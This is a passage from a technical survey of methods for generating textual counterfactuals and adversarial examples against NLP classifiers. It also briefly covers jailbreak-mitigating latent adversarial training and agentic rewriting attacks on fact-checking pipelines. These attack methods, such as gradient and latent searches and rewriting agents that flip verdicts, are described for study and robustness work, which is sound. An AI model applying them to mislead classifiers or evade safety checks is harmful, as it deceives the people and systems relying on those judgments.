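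Zhao and colleagues trained their version of ARAE on English sentences of up to ten words. The encoder turns a sentence into 300 numbers, and an added network, the inverter, maps these to the 100 numbers of z′. The generator and decoder then turn z′ back into a sentence.

### Widening and shrinking searches

The simpler of their two algorithms needs only the classifier's labels:

1. Turn the original text into its vector z′ and set the radius r to 0.
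2. Draw 100 random vectors at distances between r and r + 0.01 from z′.
3. Decode each vector and query the classifier with the resulting text.
4. If no text gets a new label, raise r by 0.01 and return to step 2. Otherwise, return the successful text whose vector is nearest to z′.

If the first success lies at a distance of 0.12, this takes about 1,200 queries.

The faster algorithm starts with a wide range of distances and narrows it. Suppose the range is 0 to 1 and the nearest success so far is at 0.4. The search then draws 100 vectors at distances between 0 and 0.4. If none of them succeeds, it draws another 100 between 0.2 and 0.4. A success at 0.3 makes that the new upper end, and the search starts again from 0. Once the range is narrower than 0.01, the search moves inwards from the best distance in steps of 0.01 and stops after a fixed number of consecutive steps without success. Zhao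 and colleagues found this about four times as fast as the widening search, with similar results.

Neither algorithm guarantees the nearest text, because in 100 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one. If the boundary between two labels is flat, the shortest way across is in one particular direction. The best of 100 random draws typically makes an angle of about 75 degrees with that direction, so the distance to the boundary along it is about four times as long. The distances found by the search are therefore upper limits on the shortest distance, and may be well above it.

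*SPARTA* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to search for paraphrases that mislead models for locating the part of an image that a sentence describes. It encodes the original sentence with SONAR, a multilingual autoencoder with a billion parameters, and samples vectors from a Gaussian centred on the resulting vector. Training then shifts the sampling towards vectors that decode to more misleading paraphrases.

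### What the search finds

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on textual entailment, the task of classifying whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The search changed only the hypothesis. They tested three classifiers: a simple one that averages word embeddings, a recurrent network (LSTM), and a network that follows the grammatical structure of the sentence (TreeLSTM).

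One premise was "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling", and its hypothesis was "The man is walking his dog". All three classifiers correctly labelled the pair a contradiction until the search changed the hypothesis.

| Classifier | New hypothesis | Word edits | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged embeddings | The man is walking by the dog. | 2 | implied |
| LSTM | The person is walking a dog. | 2 | implied |
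| TreeLSTM | A man is winning a race. | 4 | neutral |

The first two new labels are plainly wrong, since the premise doesn't mention a dog. The third is debatable, because "a man" could be someone other than the man at the grill. Another example paired the premise "The man walks among the large trees" with the neutral hypothesis "The man is lost in the woods". The search changed the hypothesis to "The man is lost in a bed", and TreeLSTM labelled it a contradiction. Most readers would probably agree, which makes the new sentence a counterfactual.

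The search can also test systems that don't assign labels, as long as a program can check their output. Zhao and colleagues looked for English sentences with two verbs where Google Translate, as of October 2017, left out one of the verbs in German. Starting from a sentence about people eating in a dim restaurant, they found "People sitting in a living room eating", whose translation mentioned the sitting but not the eating.

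### Latent distance as a measure of robustness

The distance from z′ to the nearest success can measure how hard a classifier is to fool. Zhao and colleagues calculated it for 1,260 test sentences.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Average latent distance | Share of sentences with the largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged embeddings | 62.0% | 0.12 | 15% |
| LSTM | 69.6% | 0.14 | 18% |
| TreeLSTM | 89.0% | 0.26 | 66% |

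The more accurate classifiers needed larger changes. The same was true of 80 classifiers for handwritten digits, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the distance can help evaluate a classifier without labelled data. For text, this conclusion is based on three classifiers. It also can't hold in general, because a classifier that gives every text the same label is useless but would have an infinite distance.

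A small pilot study with human readers also supports this. It had 20 pairs of sentences, with four responses to each question. Readers judged 86% of the new sentences for the LSTM grammatical and 81% similar to the original. For TreeLSTM, the figures were 78% and 58%. Each percentage comes from only 80 answers, so the 23-point difference in similarity is more convincing than the 8-point difference in grammaticality. Readers didn't judge whether the correct label had changed, so the study doesn't show how many of the sentences caused real errors.

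Latent distances are comparable only within one autoencoder. If an encoder doubled all its vectors and the decoder halved them before decoding, the output texts would stay the same but every distance would double. Training the vectors to follow a standard Gaussian fixes the overall scale, but doesn't determine which texts lie next to each other.

### Choosing examples with a decision tree

One altered text may give a narrow picture of how a classifier decides. *Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars* (Lampridis, State and colleagues, 2022) therefore presents xSPELLS, a method that shows the user several texts with the original label and several with a different one. xSPELLS draws 600 random vectors in the latent space of a VAE, keeps the 200 nearest to the original text's vector, decodes them and runs the classifier on each decoded text.

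It then trains a decision tree to predict the classifier's labels from the vectors. The tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the twelfth coordinate is above 0.3, and each series of results leads to a "leaf" with one label. Texts with the original label come from the leaf that contains the original. Counter-examples must lie in other leaves, and the classifier must give them a different label. The user sees five texts of each kind and the most common words in each group.

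The five nearest counter-examples may be almost identical, so xSPELLS selects a set S that maximises

(number of vectors that S covers) − λ · (sum of the distances from S to z′)

A counter-example covers itself and its four nearest neighbours. Two similar counter-examples cover much the same vectors, so choosing both adds little coverage. Because of these diminishing returns, a greedy algorithm guarantees a minimum quality of result.

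The tree agreed with the classifiers on 97 to 99% of the neighbours. LIME, a popular method that deletes words at random and fits a linear model to the resulting labels, scored between 21% and 71% on its own neighbours. As Lampridis and colleagues define it, however, the score uses the same neighbours that trained the tree, so it is weak evidence of how well the tree matches the classifier on other nearby texts. The tree also has little effect on which counter-examples are chosen, because the method already has the classifier's label for every neighbour. The tree only excludes the few neighbours that have a different label from the original text but fall in the same leaf.

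Lampridis and colleagues tested the explanations with a simple program that guessed the classifier's label for the original text by finding the most similar text among the examples. The program guessed correctly more often with these examples than with random texts from the training data. The researchers didn't test the explanations on people, and they say that a user study is still necessary.

### Generators that learn to fool a classifier

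Sampling around each text takes many queries. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, pay most of the cost in advance by training a VAE to produce adversarial texts. They minimise

L_VAE + φ · L_adv + L_disc

The first term is the usual loss of a VAE. The second is low when the target classifier gives the generated text the wrong label, and φ (phi) sets its weight. The third comes from discriminators, networks trained to distinguish generated texts from real ones. Each label has its own discriminator, so a text that should read as a positive review has to resemble real positive reviews.

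Training requires access to the classifier's gradients, which Ren and colleagues pass back to the generator with the Gumbel-softmax trick. Once trained, the generator doesn't need to query the classifier. It produces a text in 0.014 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for TextBugger, an attack that misspells words and substitutes synonyms. The generator changed the label of 87.1% of film-review sentences and 92.8% of long reviews, both about two percentage points more than TextBugger.

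The generator can also produce texts from scratch, starting from a random vector and a chosen label. Such texts can be adversarial examples but not counterfactuals, because there is no original text to stay close to.

The discriminators had little effect on how often the generator fooled the classifier, but a large effect on whether the texts were valid, meaning people would still give them the intended label.

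| Training | Collection | Classifier fooled | Valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With discriminators | Film-review sentences | 90.2% | 75% |
| Without discriminators | Film-review sentences | 94.1% | 15% |
| With discriminators | Long film reviews | 93.9% | 73% |
| Without discriminators | Long film reviews | 94.3% | 12% |

Ren and colleagues explain that the easiest way for a generator to get a supposedly positive review labelled negative is to add negative words such as "bad". The classifier's label is then correct, so the attack fails. A generator that made the same change to an existing review and left the rest alone would be producing counterfactuals.

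Its edits are not small, though. In one negative review, "I read the novel" became "I love the book", and many other words changed too. The classifier changed from 98% confidence in "negative" to 94% in "positive", although the edited review still ends by saying the film "sucks".

### Following a gradient through the decoder

A search with access to gradients can adjust the latent vector directly. Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Latent-CF*, do this for images and loan applications. They encode the input as z, decode it, and calculate how far the classifier's output is from the desired probability. They then repeat the update

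z ← z − η · ∇_z loss(f(D(z)), y′)

where D is the decoder and η (eta) is the step size. The search stops as soon as the probability is close enough to the target, usually 50%. The loss doesn't include a distance, so only the starting point and the early stop keep the result near the original.

For images of the digits 4 and 9, this changed about 30% of the pixels, while plain gradient descent on the pixels changed 97%. The decoder rarely changes the black border of an image, since no digit in its training data extends that far. Using a VAE instead of an ordinary autoencoder made little difference. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) applies the same principle to photographs, using the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

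This works because an image decoder outputs numbers, which change gradually with z. A text decoder has to choose a word at each position. Suppose the decoder can only choose "good" or "bad" in the film phrase, and moving z along a line raises the probability of "bad" from 38% to 47% and then to 53%. The decoder writes "good" at the first two points and "bad" at the third. Between the first two points, the text and the classifier's loss don't change, so the gradient is zero. At the point where the word changes, the loss jumps and has no gradient.

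A single changed word can also affect the rest of the sentence. For example, the decoder may continue "a bad film with" differently from "a good film with". A small step along z can therefore make the loss jump by an unexpected amount.

Ren and colleagues pass blends of embeddings to the classifier, which restores the gradient, but the final words may again fail to change the label. Training a separate classifier on the latent vectors avoids the decoder during the search, but that classifier's boundary may differ from the target classifier's. Both methods still have to decode the result and query the target classifier to check whether the search succeeded.

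Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, take a single gradient step on the vector of a news item:

z* = z + 0.05 · sign(∇_z loss)

They then decode z*. The step changed the label of 15% of world news items and 33% of science and technology items, with sport and business in between. The paper gives the formula for the gradient but doesn't explain how the gradient passes through the decoder's choice of words. The success rates are also hard to interpret because the comparison starts from the decoder's reconstruction of each item, which may have little in common with the original.

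### Does a latent distance solve the problem?

A latent distance has advantages over edit distance. It can take any value, so a search can rank thousands of candidates that are all one word edit away from the original. The decoder has learned to write whole sentences, so it can change "a" to "an" or rearrange a clause without any rules. But the autoencoder determines which texts count as close, and its training doesn't ensure that close texts differ in only a few words.

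Zhao and colleagues, for example, searched near "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" and found "A man is playing an acoustic guitar", but also "A man is playing with an elephant". The elephant sentence has a similar structure to the original but a very different meaning.

The same happens with other kinds of data. Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space*, show on images and tables that a search in latent space doesn't guarantee few changes to the input. Latent-CF altered all five continuous values in every loan application. In one application, it raised the credit score from 589 to 656 and nearly halved the loan. Those changes make sense, but it also raised the interest rate from 9.2% to 11.3%, which an applicant could easily mistake for part of the reason for the decision.

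A search also starts in the wrong place if the decoder can't reproduce the original. Sooksatra and colleagues encoded a news item about American cyclists winning three Olympic medals, and the decoder turned it into a story about Indian and Australian cricket. The classifier can label both as sports news, but a search that starts from the cricket story doesn't explain how it labelled the cycling story.

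Lampridis and colleagues measured reconstruction errors on a scale from 0, for texts with the same words in the same proportions, to 1, for texts with no words in common. An autoencoder pre-trained on Wikipedia and adapted to each collection had average errors of 0.76 to 0.95. One trained on the same texts it was reconstructing had errors of 0.26 to 0.59. Even with this second autoencoder, one of the counter-examples for "what is money made of" was "what did andy hardy s father do". The classifier judged whether a question asks about a particular kind of thing, and a reader can't tell from this pair which words mattered.

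Lampridis and colleagues argue that the pre-trained autoencoder changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Some of their examples support this, but explaining why a classifier labelled a particular sentence as it did requires starting from that exact sentence. Newer autoencoders such as LLMAE, which reproduces most news texts word for word, largely solve this problem. A search can also begin by checking the reconstruction and skip texts that the autoencoder has altered. Zhao, Dua and Singh found that adjusting the inverter's vector for each text improved their results.

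A step in the latent space may change the text's correct label as well as the classifier's prediction. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes small steps preserve the correct label, and report that larger steps changed it in some cases. This weakens the case for latent distance as a measure of errors, since the most accurate classifier needed the longest steps. In a search for counterfactuals, a change in the correct label can be desirable, but the search still has to avoid altering everything else.

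One compromise is to use the latent space only to propose fluent texts, then choose the successful one that needs the fewest edits to the original. In the dog example, this method would choose "The person is walking a dog" over a sentence about winning a race if both changed the classifier's label. But it only helps if the decoder proposes at least one text that needs few edits.

### Changing a vector without writing a text

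Some questions about a classifier can be answered without a readable counterfactual. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) examines how a classifier's output would change if one attribute of a text were different, such as the gender of the person it describes. The method edits the text's vector and passes it directly to the classifier, which takes such vectors as input.

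They first split the vector x into two parts. The part x∥ contains all the information from which a linear model could predict the attribute, and x⊥ is the rest. For an attribute with two values, x∥ lies along a single direction in a space of 768 dimensions. The method leaves x⊥ unchanged and replaces x∥ with

W_a · x⊥ + b_a

This is a linear regression, fitted on texts that have the new value a. It predicts the typical x∥ for a text with that value and the same x⊥. The edit takes little computation and also works where rewriting the text would be difficult.

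Lemberger and Saillenfest compared edited vectors with the vectors of rewritten texts. The classifier predicted one of five moods from sentences about people. It gave both vectors the same label in 83% of cases when gender and mood were unrelated in the training data, and in 72% when they were correlated.

They also measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the classifier trained on correlated data, the average change was 0.225 when they rewrote the gender in the text and 0.280 when they edited the vector. For the other classifier, the changes were 0.159 and 0.013. Rewriting a sentence probably also alters its vector in ways unrelated to gender, and the classifier reacts to those too. Editing the vector isolates the attribute, but it doesn't show what the classifier would do with a rewritten text.

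On restaurant reviews, the estimates were closer to the effects of real edits. When people changed a review's opinion of the food from negative to positive, the predicted rating rose by 1.83 stars, and editing the vectors gave an estimate of 2.15. The estimate for service was further off, at 2.02 instead of 1.36, but the method ranked the four aspects of a restaurant visit in the right order.

The method can also reveal bias. Lemberger and Saillenfest changed the gender in vectors of men's biographies. Of the biographies that a classifier then correctly labelled "interior designer", it had labelled 38% "architect" before the change. This shows that gender affects the classifier's decisions, but the method doesn't produce a text that any of the men could compare with his own. Someone who can only send texts to a classifier can't use the method.

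### Turning an edited vector back into text

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) edits the vector before writing the text. For a single coordinate, if a man's biography is at the 70th percentile among men, MUtE moves it to the 70th percentile among women. For full vectors, it alternates between rotating the space and adjusting each coordinate until both groups have nearly the same distribution. To change a vector's gender, it applies the steps for one group and then reverses the steps for the other.

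An inversion model, a network trained to recover a text from its embedding, then generates the new biography. Saillenfest tested this method on 628 short biographies and compared the results with versions in which simple rules had swapped the gendered words. The table shows how many gendered words in the output had the intended gender, and how similar the output was, by BLEU, to the rule-based version.

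| Vector given to the inversion model | Intended gender | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the rule-based version | 98% | 0.79 |
| Original shifted by the average difference between the groups | 46% | 0.61 |
| Original moved by linear optimal transport | 65% | 0.60 |
| Original edited by MUtE | 85% | 0.33 |
| Original edited by a linear approximation of MUtE | 92% | 0.31 |

The first row shows the loss from inversion alone, since the model received the embedding of the correct answer. MUtE's edit accounts for most of the further drop to 0.33. Saillenfest argues that the simpler methods score higher on BLEU mainly because they change too little. This is partly right, since they often leave the gender unchanged, but the first row shows that a text can have the right gender and keep most of its wording.

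One biography describes a man with a degree from Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and a doctorate from the University of South Carolina. MUtE's version describes a woman, but it also places the college in South Carolina and changes the source of the doctorate to "Eric University in Pennsylvania". If a classifier then assigned her a different occupation, we couldn't tell whether gender or the new university was responsible.

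The edited vectors are more useful without the inversion model. Saillenfest trained an occupation classifier on 50,000 original vectors and their 50,000 edited counterparts. The typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised an occupation correctly fell from 0.171 to 0.105, while its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.1%.

### Adversarial training on hidden activations

Latent adversarial training also works without decoding, but its purpose is to make a model more robust. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes how, during training, an adversary changes the numbers inside a language model (its activations) to cause bad behaviour, and the model learns to behave well anyway. The hope is that activations represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so that the protection carries over to many different wordings.

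*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses prompts that each come with a harmful and a harmless answer. The adversary looks for a change δ (delta) that maximises

loss(harmless answer) − loss(harmful answer), with ‖δ‖ < 6

A large value means the model gives the harmful answer a higher probability. The adversary takes 16 gradient steps and shrinks δ whenever it exceeds the limit. Training then adjusts the model to lower the same value, and the two phases alternate. Since δ is a vector of real numbers, gradient steps avoid the difficulties that words cause. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) presents a version that needs less computation and doesn't update all the model's weights.

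The adversary's changes need not correspond to any text, so the model may learn to resist activations that no prompt could cause. A real prompt may also cause a change larger than the limit. In the HotFlip experiments on news items, training on embeddings with added noise protected the classifier much less than training on altered texts did. The noise was a different kind of change, and the model was much smaller, but the result is a reason to also test a model trained on altered activations against actual texts.

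## Language models that write the edit

A decoder that produces a whole sentence from a vector can easily change words unrelated to the label. A language model can instead start from the original text and rewrite only parts of it. It has learned which words fit a context, so it needs no hand-built table of replacements, and it can adjust the neighbouring words so the result reads naturally. But it has no information about where the target classifier's boundary lies, so a program still has to run the classifier on each new text. The program also has to measure how far each new text is from the original.

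### CLOSS: candidate words from optimised vectors

CLOSS, the method that Pope and Fern present in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, moves embeddings along a gradient but never rounds them to the nearest word. A language model turns them into candidate words instead. The method begins by minimising

loss(f(E′), y′) + Σ_j |e′_j − e_j|

Here e_j is the embedding of token j in the original text, e′_j is its altered version, and E′ is the list of all altered embeddings. The second term sums the absolute changes, which tends to keep most of the text unchanged during optimisation.

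After each of 30 gradient steps, CLOSS passes the altered embeddings through the classifier's network and then through an output layer that scores every vocabulary entry at every position. At each position it picks the highest-scoring token that is neither the original nor already a candidate, so 30 steps give 30 candidates per position. The classifiers began as language models such as BERT, but training them to classify changed their internal vectors. The original output layer no longer matches those vectors, so Pope and Fern retrain it on the 1,000 texts they want to edit.

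CLOSS then estimates how much each substitution contributes when combined with others. It uses Shapley values, a measure from game theory of what a player adds to a team. Let V(L) be how far a set L of simultaneous substitutions moves the classifier's score towards y′. For sets of one fixed size, the value of a substitution s is

SV(s) = (average V of the sets with s) − (average V of the sets without s)

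Testing word changes in sets can find combinations that a ranking of single words misses. In "a good film with great acting", suppose changing "good" to "dull" or "great" to "poor" lowers the probability of "positive" by only 0.05, but making both changes lowers it by 0.85. Suppose also that changing "film" to "movie" has no effect. If the changes are tested in pairs, the value of each change is the average drop for the pairs that include it minus the drop for the pair that doesn't. "Dull" and "poor" each have a value of (0.85 + 0.05)/2 − 0.05 = 0.40, and "movie" has a value of 0.05 − 0.85 = −0.80.

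Trying every set would take too long, so CLOSS samples random sets of substitutions only at the positions with the strongest gradients. Each query tests all the substitutions in a set at once. With the default settings, about 300 queries test each substitution five times on average, regardless of the text's length.

A beam search assembles the final text. It extends each partly edited text with the 15 substitutions that have the best Shapley values, ranks the results by the probability of y′ minus the share of tokens changed, and keeps the best 15. It stops at the first text with the desired label.

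Pope and Fern removed parts of the method in turn to see what each contributes. These are the results for BERT on film reviews of up to 100 words, with at most 15% of the tokens changed.

| Version | Failed | Tokens changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.1% | 2.8% | 99 |
| Without Shapley values | 11.6% | 5.1% | 116 |
| Without optimising the embeddings | 8.4% | 3.2% | 95 |
| Without retraining the output layer | 7.5% | 2.9% | 102 |

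The Shapley values matter most, and a wider beam doesn't make up for leaving them out. Optimising the embeddings halves the failures but makes the text slightly less natural, probably because some of the optimised vectors don't resemble those of any real text.

Across two tasks and two classifiers, CLOSS failed about as often as the tuned version of HotFlip, but it changed fewer tokens and produced text with much lower perplexity. Eight people who ranked the grammar of edited reviews gave CLOSS an average rank of 1.54, BERT-ATTACK 1.68 and HotFlip 2.50. CLOSS needs about 540 queries per short review, compared with 230 for HotFlip.

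CLOSS often changes one or two sentiment words while the rest of the review still supports the old label. These edits show that the classifier relies on very few words, but a reader might well keep the old label, which would make the text an adversarial example too. CLOSS can't delete words and sometimes garbles a phrase into non-words instead. It also needs the classifier's gradients and works only on classifiers built from language models.

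### MiCE: masking and refilling

In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021) present MiCE, a method that replaces whole phrases using T5, a language model trained to fill gaps in text. The new phrase may be longer or shorter than the old one.

MiCE first trains T5 to connect words with labels. Given a positive review, for example, it hides the 20 to 55% of tokens with the largest gradients, writes "positive" in front and trains T5 to restore the hidden words. To turn a new positive review into a negative one, MiCE hides the most influential tokens, writes "negative" in front and uses T5 to fill the gaps.

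MiCE runs a binary search over the share of tokens to hide, between 0 and 55%, because hiding too much text causes unnecessary changes and hiding too little may not change the label. If hiding 27.5% produces the desired label, for example, it can try about 14% next. T5 writes 15 versions at each of four shares, and the classifier labels them all. If none gets the desired label, the search continues from the three most promising versions, for up to three rounds in total.

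MiCE changed the classifier's label for every film review in the test, with edits amounting to 17 to 19% of the words. It succeeded on 99% of newsgroup posts with edits amounting to 26 to 27% of the words, and on 92 to 95% of reading-comprehension questions with edits amounting to about a third. The edited texts were about as predictable to a language model as the originals.

Training T5 mainly makes its edits smaller. When T5 is given the labels both in training and when it edits, it changes an average of 17% of the words in film reviews. Without labels at either stage it changes 37%, though more than 99% of the edits still flip the label. A search that tries enough fluent versions will evidently find one that flips the label, but an editor given the target label needs to change much less of the text.

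The edits can expose what a classifier has learned. In one enthusiastic review, MiCE changed only the rating at the end, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier's prediction changed to negative. Ross and colleagues then examined all the very small edits and found that MiCE removed and inserted ratings far more often than their frequency in the reviews would suggest. The classifier had learned to rely on the rating, sometimes apparently ignoring the rest of the review.

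People who edited 76 of the same reviews by hand changed 15% of the words, compared with 18% for MiCE. MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people changed. This low overlap isn't necessarily a fault, because the people were trying to change the review's true label, while MiCE is designed to change the label the classifier predicts.

Neither CLOSS nor MiCE measures how far the meaning has moved, as Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023) object in *TIGTEC*. Their own method replaces one important word at a time, using a masked language model, and ranks the results by

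p(y′ | x′) − α · (1 − cos(x, x′))/2

where the cosine compares sentence embeddings and α sets the importance of staying close. They warn against taking the embeddings from a sentiment classifier itself, since it may treat two favourable reviews as similar even if they are about different things.

### Polyjuice: choosing the kind of edit

In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-2 on pairs of sentences, one an edited version of the other. The user chooses what kind of edit to make. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* lists eight kinds, including negation, changing a quantity, and inserting, deleting or shuffling phrases. For the film phrase, "negation" might give "not a good film with a slow start", and "delete" might give "a film with a slow start".

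The user can also mark where the change should go. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), researchers used Polyjuice to generate 16 versions of each text, eight with no position specified and eight with blanks in place of the words for a sensitive attribute. Some versions still contained blank markers, which the researchers had to remove.

Polyjuice generates its edits without querying the target classifier. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a user can turn them into explanations by running the classifier on every edited text and keeping those that change its prediction most. The user doesn't choose a label either, so people still have to label the new texts before using them as training data, as *AutoCAD* (2022) points out. Polyjuice's GPT-2 model also had to learn from existing pairs of originals and counterfactuals, which many tasks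 lack.

In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, El Zini and Awad (2022) compared Polyjuice with MiCE on restaurant reviews. They divided the distance between the original and the counterfactual by the distance between the original and the nearest real review with the desired label. A low ratio means the edit stayed close to the original. Polyjuice's ratios were mostly below 0.2, while MiCE's tended to be higher. They also measured how closely each method's counterfactuals resembled real reviews with the desired label, and which method did better depended on how many neighbouring reviews the measure included.

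They also tested stability, meaning whether similar inputs lead to similar counterfactuals. Small changes meant to preserve a review's meaning altered Polyjuice's counterfactuals less than MiCE's. For the most similar pairs of reviews, however, Polyjuice was more stable only when the desired label was positive, and MiCE was more stable when it was negative.

This comparison is probably biased toward Polyjuice, because El Zini and Awad measured distance with embeddings from models such as GPT-2, on which Polyjuice is based. They also don't report how often each method changed the label, and a method can stay close to the original more easily if it doesn't have to produce a particular label. MiCE's lower stability is still plausible, because it uses the classifier's gradients to choose which positions to edit, and those gradients may shift when a few words change.

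### Prompting for a minimal edit

Current language models can follow instructions, so a user can ask one for the smallest edit that would change a text's label. If the same model is also the classifier, the result is a self-generated counterfactual, which is meant to explain the model's own prediction. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues tested this by having the model label a text, edit it to get the opposite label, and then label the edited text.

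The table gives results for the simplest prompt. "Flipped" is the share of edits that changed the model's own label, and "edit size" is the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. The entailment task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | Film reviews: flipped | Film reviews: edit size | Entailment: flipped | Entailment: edit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
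| Llama 3, 1B | 3% | 50% | 22% | 26% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 80% | 30% | 65% | 24% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 82% | 12% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 17% | 39% | 53% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 65% | 27% | 80% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 94% | 22% | 94% | 23% |

Across the ten models in the study, each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in how often a model's edits flipped its own label. Size was much less closely related to how close the edits stayed to the original. Larger models made more of their changes in the passages that people had marked as evidence for the label. All ten models date from 2024, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

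The prompt also affects how much of the text the model changes. One of the paper's sample texts is "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." The plain prompt produced "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", seven word edits away. When the model had to list the words responsible for its label and then change only those, it replaced just "dull", "predictable" and "failed".

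This two-step prompt gave the closest edits in 15 of 20 settings. Its flip rate was higher than the plain prompt's in 11 settings and lower in nine, mostly with the larger Qwen models, although Kalyvas and colleagues write at one point that it lowers the flip rate. Keeping the first answer in the conversation while the model writes the edit gave the highest flip rate in 12 settings.

### Do models know their own boundaries?

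The size of an edit doesn't show whether a smaller one would have been enough. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues checked this using tables that contain every possible combination of values for a few features. One table describes 1,600 houses by area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers put each row into words and asked the model whether the house would cost more than $1.5 million. With an answer for every row, they could take any house and find the nearest one for which the model's prediction was different.

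When the prompt didn't ask for minimal edits, the models changed more than they needed to. The reasoning model o3 flipped its prediction every time, but its edits overshot the nearest successful edit by 16% of the full range for incomes, 42% for houses and 50% for heart disease. When it had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases. When the prompt asked for minimal edits, only about 40% of the edits succeeded, and those overshot by only 1 to 2%.

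On average, the models found the exact minimum in 3% of cases with the first prompt and 15% with the second, and no model exceeded 32% on any table. Twenty rewordings of each prompt, tested on one model, made little difference.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the edits failed because the boundary moves when the question is reworded, or because the models can't compare distances. Of the failed edits they checked, 91% stayed on the wrong side of the boundary under all 50 rewordings of the prediction task. The weaker models did have trouble comparing distances, but o3 picked the nearest of four houses every time.

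The written reasoning of another model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, suggests a better explanation. In the 30 examples the researchers read, it never tried to predict its own answer to the edited question, and wrote as if it had to guess some other model's boundary. Telling it to predict its own answers raised the share of valid edits only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and many of the predictions were wrong. The poor predictions are perhaps unsurprising, because ordinary training doesn't reward a model for knowing how it would answer in a separate conversation. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not hold for later ones.

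More capable models had no clear advantage here, whereas size helped a great deal with film reviews. The tasks differ in how precisely a model must locate its decision boundary. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" usually takes a review well past the boundary, but choosing between adding 200 and 300 square feet to a house requires locating it accurately. A model can therefore have a high flip rate on reviews and still be poor at identifying the smallest change that would work.

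### Steering the sampling noise

Prompting a model to stay close to a text gives little control over how close it stays. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) adds a setting to control this. The aim is to show students a better version of their work that still resembles what they wrote.

A language model gives every possible next token v a score ℓ_v. The Gumbel Machine adds a random number g_v to each score, as in the Gumbel-softmax trick, but picks the token with the largest sum instead of blending tokens. It can then reuse the same random numbers for a new text.

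The method first goes through the student's text and draws random numbers that would have made the model write exactly that text. At each position, the actual token must have the largest sum. Then it changes the prompt to ask for a different score on a marking scheme, obtains new scores ℓ′_v and chooses the token with the largest

ℓ′_v + β · g_v

A larger β makes the original wording more likely to stay. Suppose the recovered number is 1.5 for each original word in the film phrase and −0.5 for its main rival. With β = 0.1, the original word gains an advantage of 0.2. If the model, given the new prompt, scores "movie" 0.1 higher than "film" and "bad" 2 higher than "good", then "film" stays and "bad" replaces "good". Once β exceeds 1, the advantage is greater than 2, so "good" stays as well and the edit fails.

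The method stores the numbers by position, which is a weakness when the new text gains or loses a word. After an insertion, the numbers make each later word of the original more likely one position before the place where it now belongs.

McNichols and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B on summaries by school pupils and essays by university students learning English. They also trained the model to prefer texts that had earned the requested score. In the table, similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the character edit distance to the length of the longer text. Agreement measures how well the requested score matches an automatic marker's score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

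| Version | Summaries: similarity | Summaries: agreement | Essays: similarity | Essays: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.314 | 0.183 | 0.305 | 0.188 |
| Prompt and noise | 0.560 | 0.168 | 0.402 | 0.148 |
| Training without noise | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
| Training and noise | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

For the trained model, reusing the noise made the summaries more similar to the originals with almost no downside. For the essays, it doubled the similarity but lowered the agreement by a third. The edits were still about half the length of an essay, so the edited essays are much further from the originals than a counterfactual should be.

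Four teachers compared the Gumbel Machine's summaries with those from a prompt that asked for minimal edits. When they judged one summary closer to the pupil's text, it was the Gumbel Machine's 62% of the time. They rated the two about equally useful overall, but usually preferred the Gumbel Machine's summary when they also judged it closer.

### Agents that rewrite against a classifier

Language models can also run the search themselves. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) used one language-model agent to rewrite claims and another to revise its instructions after failed attempts. They tested the agents on systems that look up evidence and judge whether a claim is true. The agents received only the final verdict and could make only ten queries per claim.

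Rewrites by language models changed the verdict for 20 to 40% of claims on modern systems built on language models, and for 97% on an older system with a fixed method of looking up evidence. Word-substitution attacks changed at most 3.9% on the modern systems. The comparison is uneven because the word-substitution attacks need probabilities and had to work on substitutes for the target system. A defence based on patterns in the successful rewrites reduced the success rate by up to 65%.

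The agents aim to preserve a claim's meaning, but they don't try to change as few words as possible. A successful rewrite can therefore expose an error without showing which part of the wording caused it.

### Checking the edit from outside

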